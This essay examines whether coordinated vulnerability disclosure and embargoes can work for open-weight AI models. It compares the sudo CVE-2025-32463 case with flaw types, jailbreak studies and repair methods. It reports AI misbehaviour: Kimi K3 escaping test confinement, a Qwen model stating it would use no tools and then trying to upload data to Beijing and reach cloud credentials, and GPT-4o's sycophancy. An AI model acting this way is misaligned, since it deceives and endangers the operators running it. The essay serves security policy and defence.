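# Coordinated fixes for open-weight AI models that cannot be patched after download

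## How security flaws are fixed in secret before they are announced

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers and users never meant to allow. The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected version that the supplier publishes and users install. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately to the people who can write the patch and telling everyone else at an agreed later time. Security engineers call the period of secrecy an embargo.

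Embargoes exist because attackers read security announcements too. If the finder of a flaw publishes it on the day of discovery, attackers get a description of it before users have any way to fix it. If the finder waits, the announcement and the patch can come out together. But users then go on running a flawed program for weeks without knowing it, and an attacker may already have found the same flaw. Embargoes therefore depend on attackers rarely, if ever, finding a flaw on their own before the patch is ready.

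It is much less clear that keeping a flaw secret while a fix is prepared is worthwhile for open-weight AI models. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, and its developer cannot correct the copies afterwards. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the fix then reaches the copies in use. Even in ordinary software, fixes fall well short of reaching every copy.

### One bug from start to finish

Sudo is a small Linux program that lets a permitted user run a command as root, the account with full control of the machine. In June 2023, version 1.9.14 introduced a bug in a little-used option called chroot, which makes sudo treat a given folder as the top of the file system. Sudo began reading settings from inside that folder before it had finished checking what the user was allowed to do. On a machine with the default configuration, any ordinary user could put a settings file there that made sudo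 load the user's own code and run it as root.

Rich Mirch, a researcher at Stratascale, found the bug, and *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025) records what followed. Mirch wrote to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, on 1 April 2025, heard nothing, and wrote again two days later, when the two began discussing the report. Miller had a patch for a second flaw from the same report within the week, but the chroot bug took longer. Mirch asked for news four more times before the patch arrived on 9 June. Mirch tested it the next day and proposed a timetable for going public. On 23 June the patch went to a private mailing list of operating system distributors, the organisations that package Linux and similar systems for users. Everything became public on 30 June, 90 days after the first message.

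The distributors used their week of advance notice to prepare fixes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), the company's internal ticket for the bug, was opened on 24 June with a deadline of 30 June. Ubuntu's *USN-7604-1* (2025), the notice that corrected packages were available, is dated 30 June. That same morning, Miller (2025) posted the public advisory, *CVE-2025-32463*, which described the flaw, listed the affected versions (1.9.14 to 1.9.17) and the fixed version (1.9.17p1), and named who deserved credit. CVE-2025-32463 is the bug's number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue that helps people confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

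If Mirch had published on 1 April, attackers would have known how to exploit the flaw for 69 days while machines had no patch and, by Mirch's account, no workaround. That probably overstates the benefit of secrecy, because more people would have been looking for a fix after publication. The patch essentially undid the 2023 change, and somebody might well have suggested that sooner. The newer text of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that a small closed group is less likely to arrive at the best possible fix.

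The bug remained a threat after 30 June. Mirch's public write-up included working attack code, and on 29 September CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the bug to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. SecurityWeek had seen no earlier reports of attacks, and noted that federal agencies had three weeks to deal with the bug. So three months after a free and simple patch came out, there were still enough unpatched machines to be worth attacking.

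### Who keeps the secret, and for how long

Sudo's one maintainer is "upstream", meaning at the source from which everyone else takes the code, and the distributors are "downstream". The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises upstream projects to set up an intake for reports, a private place to develop patches, and an embargo list of people to warn early, all before any report arrives. Many projects also limit how long they will keep a flaw secret, often to 90 days. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, gives 90 days as the maximum for those projects in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

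The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is too large for one maintainer, so it has a security team, a private list of officers who check reports and help the developers responsible for the faulty part. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team prefers to release a fix as soon as one exists. It will wait up to 7 days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 if everyone agrees that the bug is critical enough, but only to allow time to organise testing and large rollouts. The team can't sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body.

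The mailing list that received the sudo patch is a separate institution, run by the Openwall project. It is a backchannel, a private channel through which selected parties learn of a flaw before the public does. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 Linux distributions as members, among them Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and Amazon's, plus four other systems on a slightly wider list. Openwall accepts embargoes of up to 14 days and prefers fewer than 7. It counts from the first message to the list, whether or not anybody has a fix, while the kernel team counts from when the fix is ready. For that reason the kernel team tells people who report flaws not to contact the distributors' list until the developers have accepted a patch. The 14 days are therefore mostly time for packaging and testing. Working out what to change takes longer and happens beforehand,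 under a much looser limit.

The conditions for membership help make early warning worth the risk. A distributor needs at least a year's public record of shipping fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, because a week's notice would do little for the users of a slower one. Someone already trusted must also vouch for the applicant. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to make the repair, not with customers or the rest of their company. They also may not release an unexplained fix early, because that would reveal the flaw to anyone watching for changes. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must post enough detail on a public list for non-members to make the repair themselves.

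A coordinator can step in when a flaw affects many suppliers at once or a supplier does not answer. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. CERT/CC says it checks the report, contacts the supplier, sets a publication date, helps to develop and test a patch if necessary, and where possible gets the patch to downstream suppliers privately before the announcement. If the original supplier does not respond, CERT/CC still tries to warn the downstream suppliers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally commits it to publishing after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attacks are under way, or later if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. The argument for a firm deadline is that finders who see no prospect of publication tend to publish by themselves,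 often with working attack code, to force the supplier to act. AI developers have also begun to build reporting channels, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found them fragmented.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A modern AI model is stored mostly as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to the ones its developer wants. To run the model, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The software for doing this is standard and widely available, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

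To correct a model's behaviour, a developer normally trains it further and saves the result as a new checkpoint, which is a saved version of the weights. The old checkpoint is unchanged. A hosted provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access, can replace the old checkpoint or put a filter in front of it, and every customer gets the change with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only upload the new checkpoint and hope that people download it. The old file doesn't expire and works without any connection to the developer. Removing it from the website stops new downloads from there, but people can still use the copies they have and upload them elsewhere. Removal also doesn't affect derivatives, which are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions that others have made from the original. A licence may oblige users to update, but the developer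 would have to find them to enforce it.

Nobody can recall a copy of sudo 1.9.15 either, but sudo is easier to fix for two reasons. First, it has a patch channel, a route by which a supplier can deliver a fix to copies already in use. Linux distributors run update services, and administrators are used to taking packages from them. Second, the owner of a machine with a flawed sudo wants the patch, because the owner is the likely victim of the flaw.

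People who hold model weights may not want a fix. If the flaw endangers them, for instance because somebody planted a hidden trigger in the training data, they have the same motive to update as sudo users. But many of the flaws that worry people concern safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. If someone finds a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the developer can publish a checkpoint that resists it, but a person who wants the harmful help is both the attacker and the owner of the machine, and has every reason to keep the old checkpoint.

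### Five conditions for a useful embargo

The rules and the sudo case suggest what has to be true for an embargo to repay the weeks in which users know nothing. No institution lists the conditions in quite this form, but each of them is visible in somebody's policy:

1. The people who know the secret can make a fix in the time available.
2. The fix reaches most copies soon after publication.
3. Those who need early warning are few, and the reporter can tell who they are.
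4. The secret holds until the agreed date.
5. Publishing the fix helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Software developers are generally good at producing fixes, because a bug usually sits in a particular piece of code. A developer who understands the bug can change that code, rerun the attack and see it fail, as Mirch did on 10 June. The time this takes varies widely. The Sudo fix took 69 days. The kernel team took three days to fix a flaw that researchers reported on 11 May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Another major Linux security flaw revealed* (2026). CERT/CC accepts that some suppliers never produce a patch, or never try to, so it is prepared to publish a flaw without one.

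Getting the fix onto machines is the weakest part of the process. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), online services and app stores can often bring a patch to most customers quickly, while traditional software lags because somebody has to install the update. Repairing many embedded and internet-connected devices means installing new firmware or physically replacing the device, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly, if at all. Openwall's 10-day requirement does not address this problem because it covers when a distributor makes a corrected package available, not when anyone installs it. The attacks on sudo in September 2025 exploited this delay between release and installation.

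Ordinary embargoes give a head start to people who will update, but some machines stay vulnerable for months or permanently. It would be unfair to expect more of open-weight models. They should be judged on whether a comparable group of users is willing to update, and on how much of the danger comes from copies outside that group.

Early warning is easier for Linux than for other software because two dozen organisations on one list cover a large share of the systems that need a patch, and each has a track record that outsiders can check. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists flaws that affect unidentifiable downstream suppliers as a standard problem. CERT/CC faced an extreme case in machine learning when it published a note that slightly altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. It then had to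 ask whom it should have warned, because the inventors of the method had not deployed the systems and nobody could tell which products contained a model trained that way.

Secrecy rests almost entirely on trust and is usually short. Openwall (2026) logged 139 embargoed reports to its private lists from January to October 2026. The median embargo lasted 6.73 days and the mean 8.62. Suppliers tend to keep to similar lengths each time. Embargoes for the encryption library OpenSSL always lasted about two weeks, and those for the name-server software BIND lasted between one and two days. Most embargoes ended close to the date the reporter had proposed, but some ended far from it. A kernel flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag had a planned embargo of five days and was public in four hours. The longest embargo, at nearly 58 days, was for a report about two programs that start up a computer. Its sender had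 asked for 90 days, and it was eventually published under the heading "AI slop", so the extremes in these data need careful interpretation. The averages also don't show which flaws an attacker had found independently, making secrecy useless from the start. AI tools make such discoveries more likely, and since spring 2026 maintainers have disagreed about whether embargoes still make sense.

The hardest condition to judge is whether publication favours the defender, because anyone can compare the old code with the patched code and work out what was wrong. In the May 2026 case that TechRadar reported, the fix went into the kernel's public code on 14 May, and an independent attack based on it appeared shortly afterwards and ended the embargo. The plan had been to wait until 20 May, but Openwall's records show that the distributors got less than three and a half hours of private notice. Openwall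 generally counts a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. It lets people who report flaws hold back their attack code for up to 30 days after the announcement, to match the time in which others could be expected to write their own.

Whether publication does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how many people install the patch, and how fast. With sudo, administrators could close the hole on the day that attackers learned of it, and the first known attacks came much later, so publication seems to have helped anyone who updated. Owners of devices that will never get new firmware are worse off after publication, since the flaw stays and more people know about it. CERT/CC still publishes because it believes vulnerabilities routinely become public anyway, often before suppliers have had a fair chance to fix them.

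## Which flaws in an open-weight model can be fixed, and by whom

Open-weight models can have at least four kinds of flaw. The software that runs the weights may contain a bug. The model may behave in ways that harm whoever is running it. A safeguard against misuse may fail. Or the model may be good at something dangerous. Whether an embargo is worthwhile depends on the kind of flaw, because different people are responsible for fixing each kind, and some people who hold copies of the model would not want the fix.

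### Bugs in the software around the weights

A model's weights need other programs to load and run them. A file loader reads the numbers from disk, an inference engine does the calculations, and a chat template lays out the conversation in the format the developer used in training. Bugs in these parts are ordinary software bugs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) classes reports of them as "infrastructure reports". Its examples include CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much of machine learning depends on.

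CVE-2025-32434, a bug in PyTorch, is typical. PyTorch can open a type of model file that may contain program code as well as numbers, so opening a file from a stranger is dangerous. PyTorch offered a setting that was supposed to load the numbers and refuse the code, but in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run an attacker's code even with the setting on. The developers fixed this in version 2.6.0, released in January 2025. The public catalogue entry followed in April, so anyone who had already updated was protected from this bug before its description was published.

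An embargo suits such a bug for the same reasons it suited the one in sudo. The bug can be fixed without changing the weights or involving the company that trained the model. Chat templates are a partial exception. Some file formats store the template with the weights, so users may get a corrected template only if they download the model again or replace the template by hand.

### Behaviour that harms the operator

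A model's behaviour can also harm its operator, the person or company that runs it. Someone may have tampered with the training data so that a secret trigger phrase makes the model act against the user's interests. The model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email (prompt injection). Or it may take actions that nobody asked for, which is more serious now that people let models run commands on their computers.

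Operators want these problems fixed, and they can take steps that a hosted provider's customers can't. They have the weights, so they can train the model further. They also control the machine it runs on, so they can disconnect it from the network, and then the model can't upload anything, whatever it generates. Both remedies are limited, because further training may not remove a trigger that nobody has identified, and an agent without network access is less useful. But operators can restrict a model on the day they hear about a problem, without waiting for the developer, so an embargo on disclosing the problem delays their response.

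Secrecy probably helps most with a hidden trigger phrase. Publishing the phrase would give a working attack to anyone who can get text in front of the model, and a short delay would let large operators filter it out first. Secrecy helps much less with an action that the model takes spontaneously, since there is no attacker to keep the details from. For example, Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of its confinement during a cybersecurity test. It did not then try to hack into anything, possibly because the test answers were freely available on the internet. A tester who learns of this can strengthen the confinement without Moonshot's help.

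Operators usually can't establish why a model behaves as it does. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody can conclusively rule out that a model will slip backdoors into the code it writes, because the training data is closed. Lambert thinks people vastly underestimate how many companies refuse to use Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models for reasons like this, even on their own servers. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which assesses Alibaba based on its Qwen 3 models, gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. Someone who reports a strange behaviour can therefore show that it happens, but usually needs the developer to explain what caused it.

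### Safeguards that fail

When a safeguard against misuse fails, an operator who wants harmful help will keep the old checkpoint, or try to remove the safeguard from a new one by further training. But a company that has built a customer service assistant on the model will want any correction the developer can offer, because it could be harmed by customers who exploit the failure. If the developer announces a correction for such companies, operators who want harmful help also learn that the old checkpoint has a weakness.

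Keeping a single jailbreak secret achieves little when so many others work. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models on behalf of Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems. Single prompts succeeded 13 per cent of the time on average, and conversations of several turns succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The success rate for conversations ranged from about 26 per cent against Google's small Gemma 3 model to 93 per cent against Mistral's Large-2. A language model judged the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The methods were familiar, such as role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Each of the five methods that the team reports worked on every model at least some of the time.

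Some developers never promised strong safeguards. Chang and colleagues cite Meta's view that the developers who build on its Llama model are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral's acknowledgement that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. A successful jailbreak of such a model would hardly surprise its developer, and a private report about it might not reach anyone who feels responsible for the problem.

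### Abilities that are dangerous in themselves

A model that is good at finding exploitable bugs is working as its developer intended, so there is no mistake in the weights to correct. Software maintainers want the same skill for defence. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but that only adds a safeguard, which an operator with bad intentions will try to get around. The flaws that need fixing are in the software where the model finds bugs. Only its maintainers, such as Todd Miller for sudo, can fix them for everyone, and they generally want to.

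An embargo can still protect each bug in the usual way, but once the weights are public, someone else is more likely to find the bug before the embargo ends. Anyone with enough computing power can use the same model to search the same code. Bugs that stayed secret because few people had the skill to look for them may not stay secret much longer, which is a reason to fix them before releasing the weights.

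Some dangerous abilities do not correspond to a flaw in other software that its maintainer could fix. If a model could help a novice develop a biological weapon, for example, no maintainer could publish a patch to protect the people at risk.

### The Qwen upload

A test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026, illustrates these distinctions. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October 2026, describes the test, which used a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere asked the model to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine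 had and read its network settings. It then wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, and immediately afterwards tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.

Cohere was running the model in a sandbox with no internet access, so nothing got out. Cohere says that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request would have gone through before anyone noticed. This is behaviour that harms the operator, who had the most reason to object to it. Nobody had attacked the model or asked it for anything harmful.

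Cohere also reports that the behaviour was very rare, appearing in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. That rate is small for one user but could matter to a large service, which might see up to 100 such calls in a week of 10 million agent turns.

To look for the cause, Cohere used prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues it. Cohere supplied the start of the model's own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model used a network address from which machines at the big cloud providers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to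 92 per cent. The share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file proxy, rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects critics' objections reported by the technology site VentureBeat. Cohere had published only one trace, or log of the model's steps, and it ends before the result of the upload call. The script Cohere released for reproducing the behaviour executes nothing and only has the model continue a text from just before the web address. The 64 addresses the model produced include hosts at Amazon and Microsoft as well as placeholders. Nobody had tested other open-weight models in the same environment, so it's hard to know whether Qwen is unusual. VentureBeat also looked for the Beijing bucket and did not find it, although it may have existed at the time of the test.

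Prefilling is the weakest part of the evidence. If a tester writes the first half of a network command, a web address is a natural way to finish it, and the jump from 4 to 92 per cent shows how strongly the tester's wording affects the result. Cohere responds that the original upload attempt happened without prefilling. That leaves one spontaneous incident on the public record and a set of experiments that are better evidence of what the model can be led to write than of what it does unaided.

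Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Most of the outside researchers in the press coverage favoured the training explanation. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains how training could have caused it. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks there. If those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. One early sceptic read the traces after Cohere released them and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was hiding its intentions.

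Cohere had a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells its own models to governments and competes directly with free ones like Qwen. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) adds that Cohere's post promotes the company's own "sovereign" models and calls on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI extend to models running on government computers. The week before, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. These circumstances don't make the trace false, and Cohere did publish material that others could check, but they are a reason to ask why the company was in such a hurry.

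### What an embargo could have done for Qwen users

Сизов dates the start of the incident to the Friday before publication, so Cohere went public about three days after the test. The press reports mention no private warning to Alibaba, and it is unclear whether Cohere gave one. If it did, Alibaba had a weekend before publication, compared with the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows a supplier. Alibaba gave no public reply in the first two days. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that the company was not immediately available outside business hours. Cornelißen reports that by 27 October it had not answered enquiries from VentureBeat and The Register.

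With more time, Alibaba could have searched its training environments for the source of the habit and trained a new checkpoint without it, but showing that the new checkpoint was better would have been laborious. Mirch could check the sudo patch by running the attack once and seeing it fail. When a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 calls, though, even an uncorrected model passes almost every test, which is also why Cohere's clean re-run is such weak evidence. If *p* is the chance of an incident on each call and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent at about 300,000 calls, so Alibaba would have needed about that many without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the new checkpoint's rate was below 1 in 100,000.

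This calculation is rough because Cohere's rate is an upper limit averaged over many tasks, and the behaviour might be much more common on some of them. Alibaba could also have tested more quickly with Cohere's prefilled prompts, which produce suspicious addresses often enough to measure. But a model that stops completing those prompts badly can still attempt an upload in other situations.

A new checkpoint would then have had to reach the people using the old one. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had recorded more than three million downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by late October. Many users also never ran Alibaba's own file. On 26 August, Willison (2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*) was already trying out compressed versions made by a third party, Unsloth. Unsloth would have had to remake its versions from the corrected weights, and its users would have had to download another 70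 or 80 gigabytes.

Operators could apply the most effective protection without Alibaba. Cornelißen advises them to block an agent's outgoing traffic except to destinations the task needs, to block the address that provides cloud access keys, and to log every tool call, including blocked ones. Operators cannot rely on the model's written reasoning for a warning, because in this case the model did the opposite of what it had written. People who use the model only for chat, without tools, do not need to act urgently. An operator could set up all of these protections within hours of reading about the problem, but an embargo of 45 or 90 days would have kept operators from knowing they should.

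A few days' notice might still have helped in two smaller ways. First, only Alibaba could say whether its practice environments wrote to buckets like the one in the trace, and including its answer in the original announcement could have prevented much of the argument about espionage. Second, the bucket was missing. If its name was free, a stranger could in principle have registered it once it became public and waited for other people's copies of the model to send files there. Alibaba Cloud could have reserved the name in advance. A short embargo works well for this sort of repair because the storage service has one owner and no downloaded copies of the model need to be updated.

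The case for telling Alibaba first depends on the behaviour having been an accident. If Alibaba had planted it, a private warning would have given the company time to remove the evidence. A reporter who seriously suspects the developer would do better to take the finding to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Cohere said it couldn't tell which explanation was right, so it had some reason to be wary of a long private exchange. But that does little to justify allowing only three days in which outside researchers could check the traces and compare other models before the headlines.

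### What counts as a reportable flaw

The Qwen upload does not fit neatly into the existing system for software vulnerabilities. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem resulting from a weakness "that can be exploited", with harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. An unprompted upload threatens confidentiality, but nobody exploited a weakness to cause it. Cattell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face and at AI Village, a group that organises public testing of AI systems, argue that machine learning needs a broader definition. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". By that definition, Cohere had found a flaw even if Alibaba intended the behaviour, unless Alibaba was willing to say that uploading files unasked was part of the design.

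Their argument starts from the fact that everyone expects a model to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one bad message through is of little use, and even thousands of these messages may only call for an update to the training data. A report of an easy way around the filter, however, is valuable. Some behaviours are unacceptable even once, but others are a problem only when enough examples accumulate to show a pattern, and then someone has to check that the examples are a fair sample. Software vulnerabilities seldom raise this difficulty, because a program usually either has one or doesn't.

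Cattell and colleagues propose a process in which a developer first publishes a model card, a document that sets out the model's purpose and limits, with measurable targets where possible. Anyone who finds a violation submits the inputs and outputs that demonstrate it. The developer checks the evidence and can reject the report as out of scope, as consistent with the model's purpose or as statistically unsound. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the developer for data that is too sensitive to show the reporter. Cattell and colleagues also propose automatic checks that a reported behaviour really occurs. The developer would repeat these checks on later versions in case the behaviour comes back.

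Such a panel would have suited the Qwen dispute. It could have asked Cohere for more than one spontaneous trace and for results from other models, and asked Alibaba about its training environments, before either company had to defend itself in public. Open weights also make checking easier. Cattell and colleagues point out that a flaw in a hosted model can't be reproduced once the provider has changed the model, whereas anyone who keeps an old open-weight checkpoint can go on testing it. But the panel would depend on developers agreeing to answer it, and Alibaba might not have agreed, since it did not answer the press.

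One reason to prefer a narrower definition is that a security team that accepts every unexpected output as a flaw will have less time for the flaws that attackers can use. When Cattell and colleagues wrote, Microsoft's bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, excluded reports of prompt injection unless the attack reached privileged information belonging to other users. Cattell and colleagues deal with the workload partly by letting developers exclude known problems that they do not intend to resolve, or cannot resolve, within a year.

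Because of that exclusion, the less a developer promises, the fewer flaws anyone can report. One of the paper's sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. Meta's model card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's was so sparse that the paper calls it incomplete for the proposal's purposes. Mistral meant its model as a base for others to build on, so arguably those builders should be responsible for the finished product. The proposal tries to limit the loophole with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for something its card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope. The panel can also recommend public disclosure of a serious problem even if the card excludes it.

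Even the wider definition excludes dangerous abilities, at least those the developer intended the model to have. A model that finds a vulnerability in sudo when asked is working as its model card describes, and the useful report is the one to sudo's maintainer. The definition does cover broken safeguards if the developer claimed in the model card that they would work. For those, the process ends when the developer accepts the report and starts repairing the model, which is enough only if the developer runs every copy.

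## What can replace a patch after the weights are downloaded

A hosted provider runs every copy of its model, so it can repair them all at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

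Providers often sell access under a name that always points to the current version of a model, so customers get changes without editing their programs. *Silent Updates* (2026), which covers nine providers, gives the example of DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", a name that has been available since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which version each name stands for. This is a very good way to deliver patches, but customers often can't tell when a provider has used it.

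A hosted provider can also switch a model off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, as Tom's Hardware explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order seemed to rest on one narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests, and Tom's Hardware reports that it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,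 2026).

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also from OpenAI. People download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot reverse the release.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can cut off a company's access to a model when the company runs downloaded weights on its own machines. Some users would count this as an advantage. By contrast, the Fable 5 order cut off a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial.

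### Five repairs and who has to act

The developer of an open-weight model can try everything OpenAI and Anthropic did, and can also publish a small add-on to the old weights. Each of these repairs, except withdrawal, works only if operators cooperate.

| Repair | What it changes | Who must act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The weights | The developer trains and uploads it, and every operator downloads it | Existing derivatives keep the old weights |
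| Add-on | A small file that loads with the old weights | The developer or a third party makes it, and every operator installs it | Operators can leave it out |
| New system prompt or chat template | The text around the user's request | Every operator | Small effect on most safety problems |
| External filter | Which requests and answers get through | Every operator | Operators can switch it off |
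| Withdrawal | Whether new users can get the model | The developer or the hosting site | Existing copies keep working |

A new checkpoint is the most thorough repair, but developers can't easily tell whether it has worked. Zingg and colleagues compare it with software patches, most of which change only a few lines. They report that cheap ways of correcting a model, such as further training or "unlearning" (training meant to remove particular knowledge), are unreliable and sometimes just leave the flaw better hidden. In their view, a developer can be certain a flaw is gone only after retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every flaw.

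That standard seems too strict. Mirch accepted the sudo patch after running the attack once and seeing it fail, and a company with a customer service assistant would benefit from a checkpoint that resisted most attacks. Retraining wouldn't provide certainty either, since Zingg and colleagues also say that a model can produce unsafe output even when its training data is entirely safe. OpenAI had an easier problem with GPT-4o because it already had an earlier version without the fault. Operators of an open-weight model can also go back to an earlier version, but this doesn't help if the first release had the flaw.

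Changing the system prompt is quick but usually weak. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction "Generate safe responses." as a baseline for its own method. The instruction made a marginal difference to toxic language and a modest difference to how many harmful requests succeeded. OpenAI used a prompt change as a stopgap until the rollback. Correcting the chat template can fix a problem completely, but only if the template caused it.

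A filter can work well against a specific technique. Anthropic built one for the Fable 5 jailbreak in less than three weeks, and a developer could publish a similar filter for an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release alongside the weights, although anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. This is less of a problem when a company runs the model for the public, because its customers can't disable the filter. But the company must pay to run a second model, and the filter will annoy some customers. Anthropic says many users complain that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad.

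Filters also need upkeep. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to new jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use their copies, so it would learn of a new jailbreak only if somebody reported it.

Withdrawing a model is worth doing if it has just come out and few people have it. Otherwise, withdrawal mainly affects people who don't have the model yet, and they can often find a copy elsewhere unless the companies hosting those copies remove them too.

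### Add-ons that work like patches

Arif and colleagues tried to make something close to a software patch. It is a list of 50 "virtual tokens", strings of numbers found by training that go where words would at the start of the model's input. The model's own weights don't change. For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, the patch adds roughly 200,000 numbers, an increase of 0.003 per cent. It would fit in a file of less than a megabyte, whereas users of Unsloth's compressed Qwen models would need to download 70 or 80 gigabytes to get corrected weights.

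To train the patch, its maker needs a second, safer model. The maker first adjusts the patch until the old model imitates the safer model's answers. The maker then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the old model, and adjusts the patch to make the safe answer more likely. The safer model can come from a different family, and the maker only needs to send it prompts and read its replies.

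On a test of toxic language, the patch reduced toxicity by 69 per cent. LoRA, a common method that trains extra weights, reduced it by 73 per cent but added about 200 times as many weights as the patch. The patch slowed the model by 2.5 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for LoRA. Patched models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the safer models they had imitated, even when attacks adapted to the model's answers. Arif and colleagues still list stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

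The results are much worse when a model needs a second fix. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxic rate was 100 per cent without a patch and 43 per cent with one. When Arif and colleagues trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58 per cent. Freezing the first patch and adding another for gender bias gave 83 per cent, and averaging two separately trained patches gave 100 per cent. Arif and colleagues conclude that simple concatenation can combine patches for several risks, which is hard to reconcile with the 83 per cent. These patches could not support security updates like those of a Linux distributor, which ships many fixes a year and expects the old ones to keep working.

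Another limitation is that the patch needs a safer model to imitate. If a jailbreak works on every available model, somebody has to train one that resists it before a patch can easily distribute the fix.

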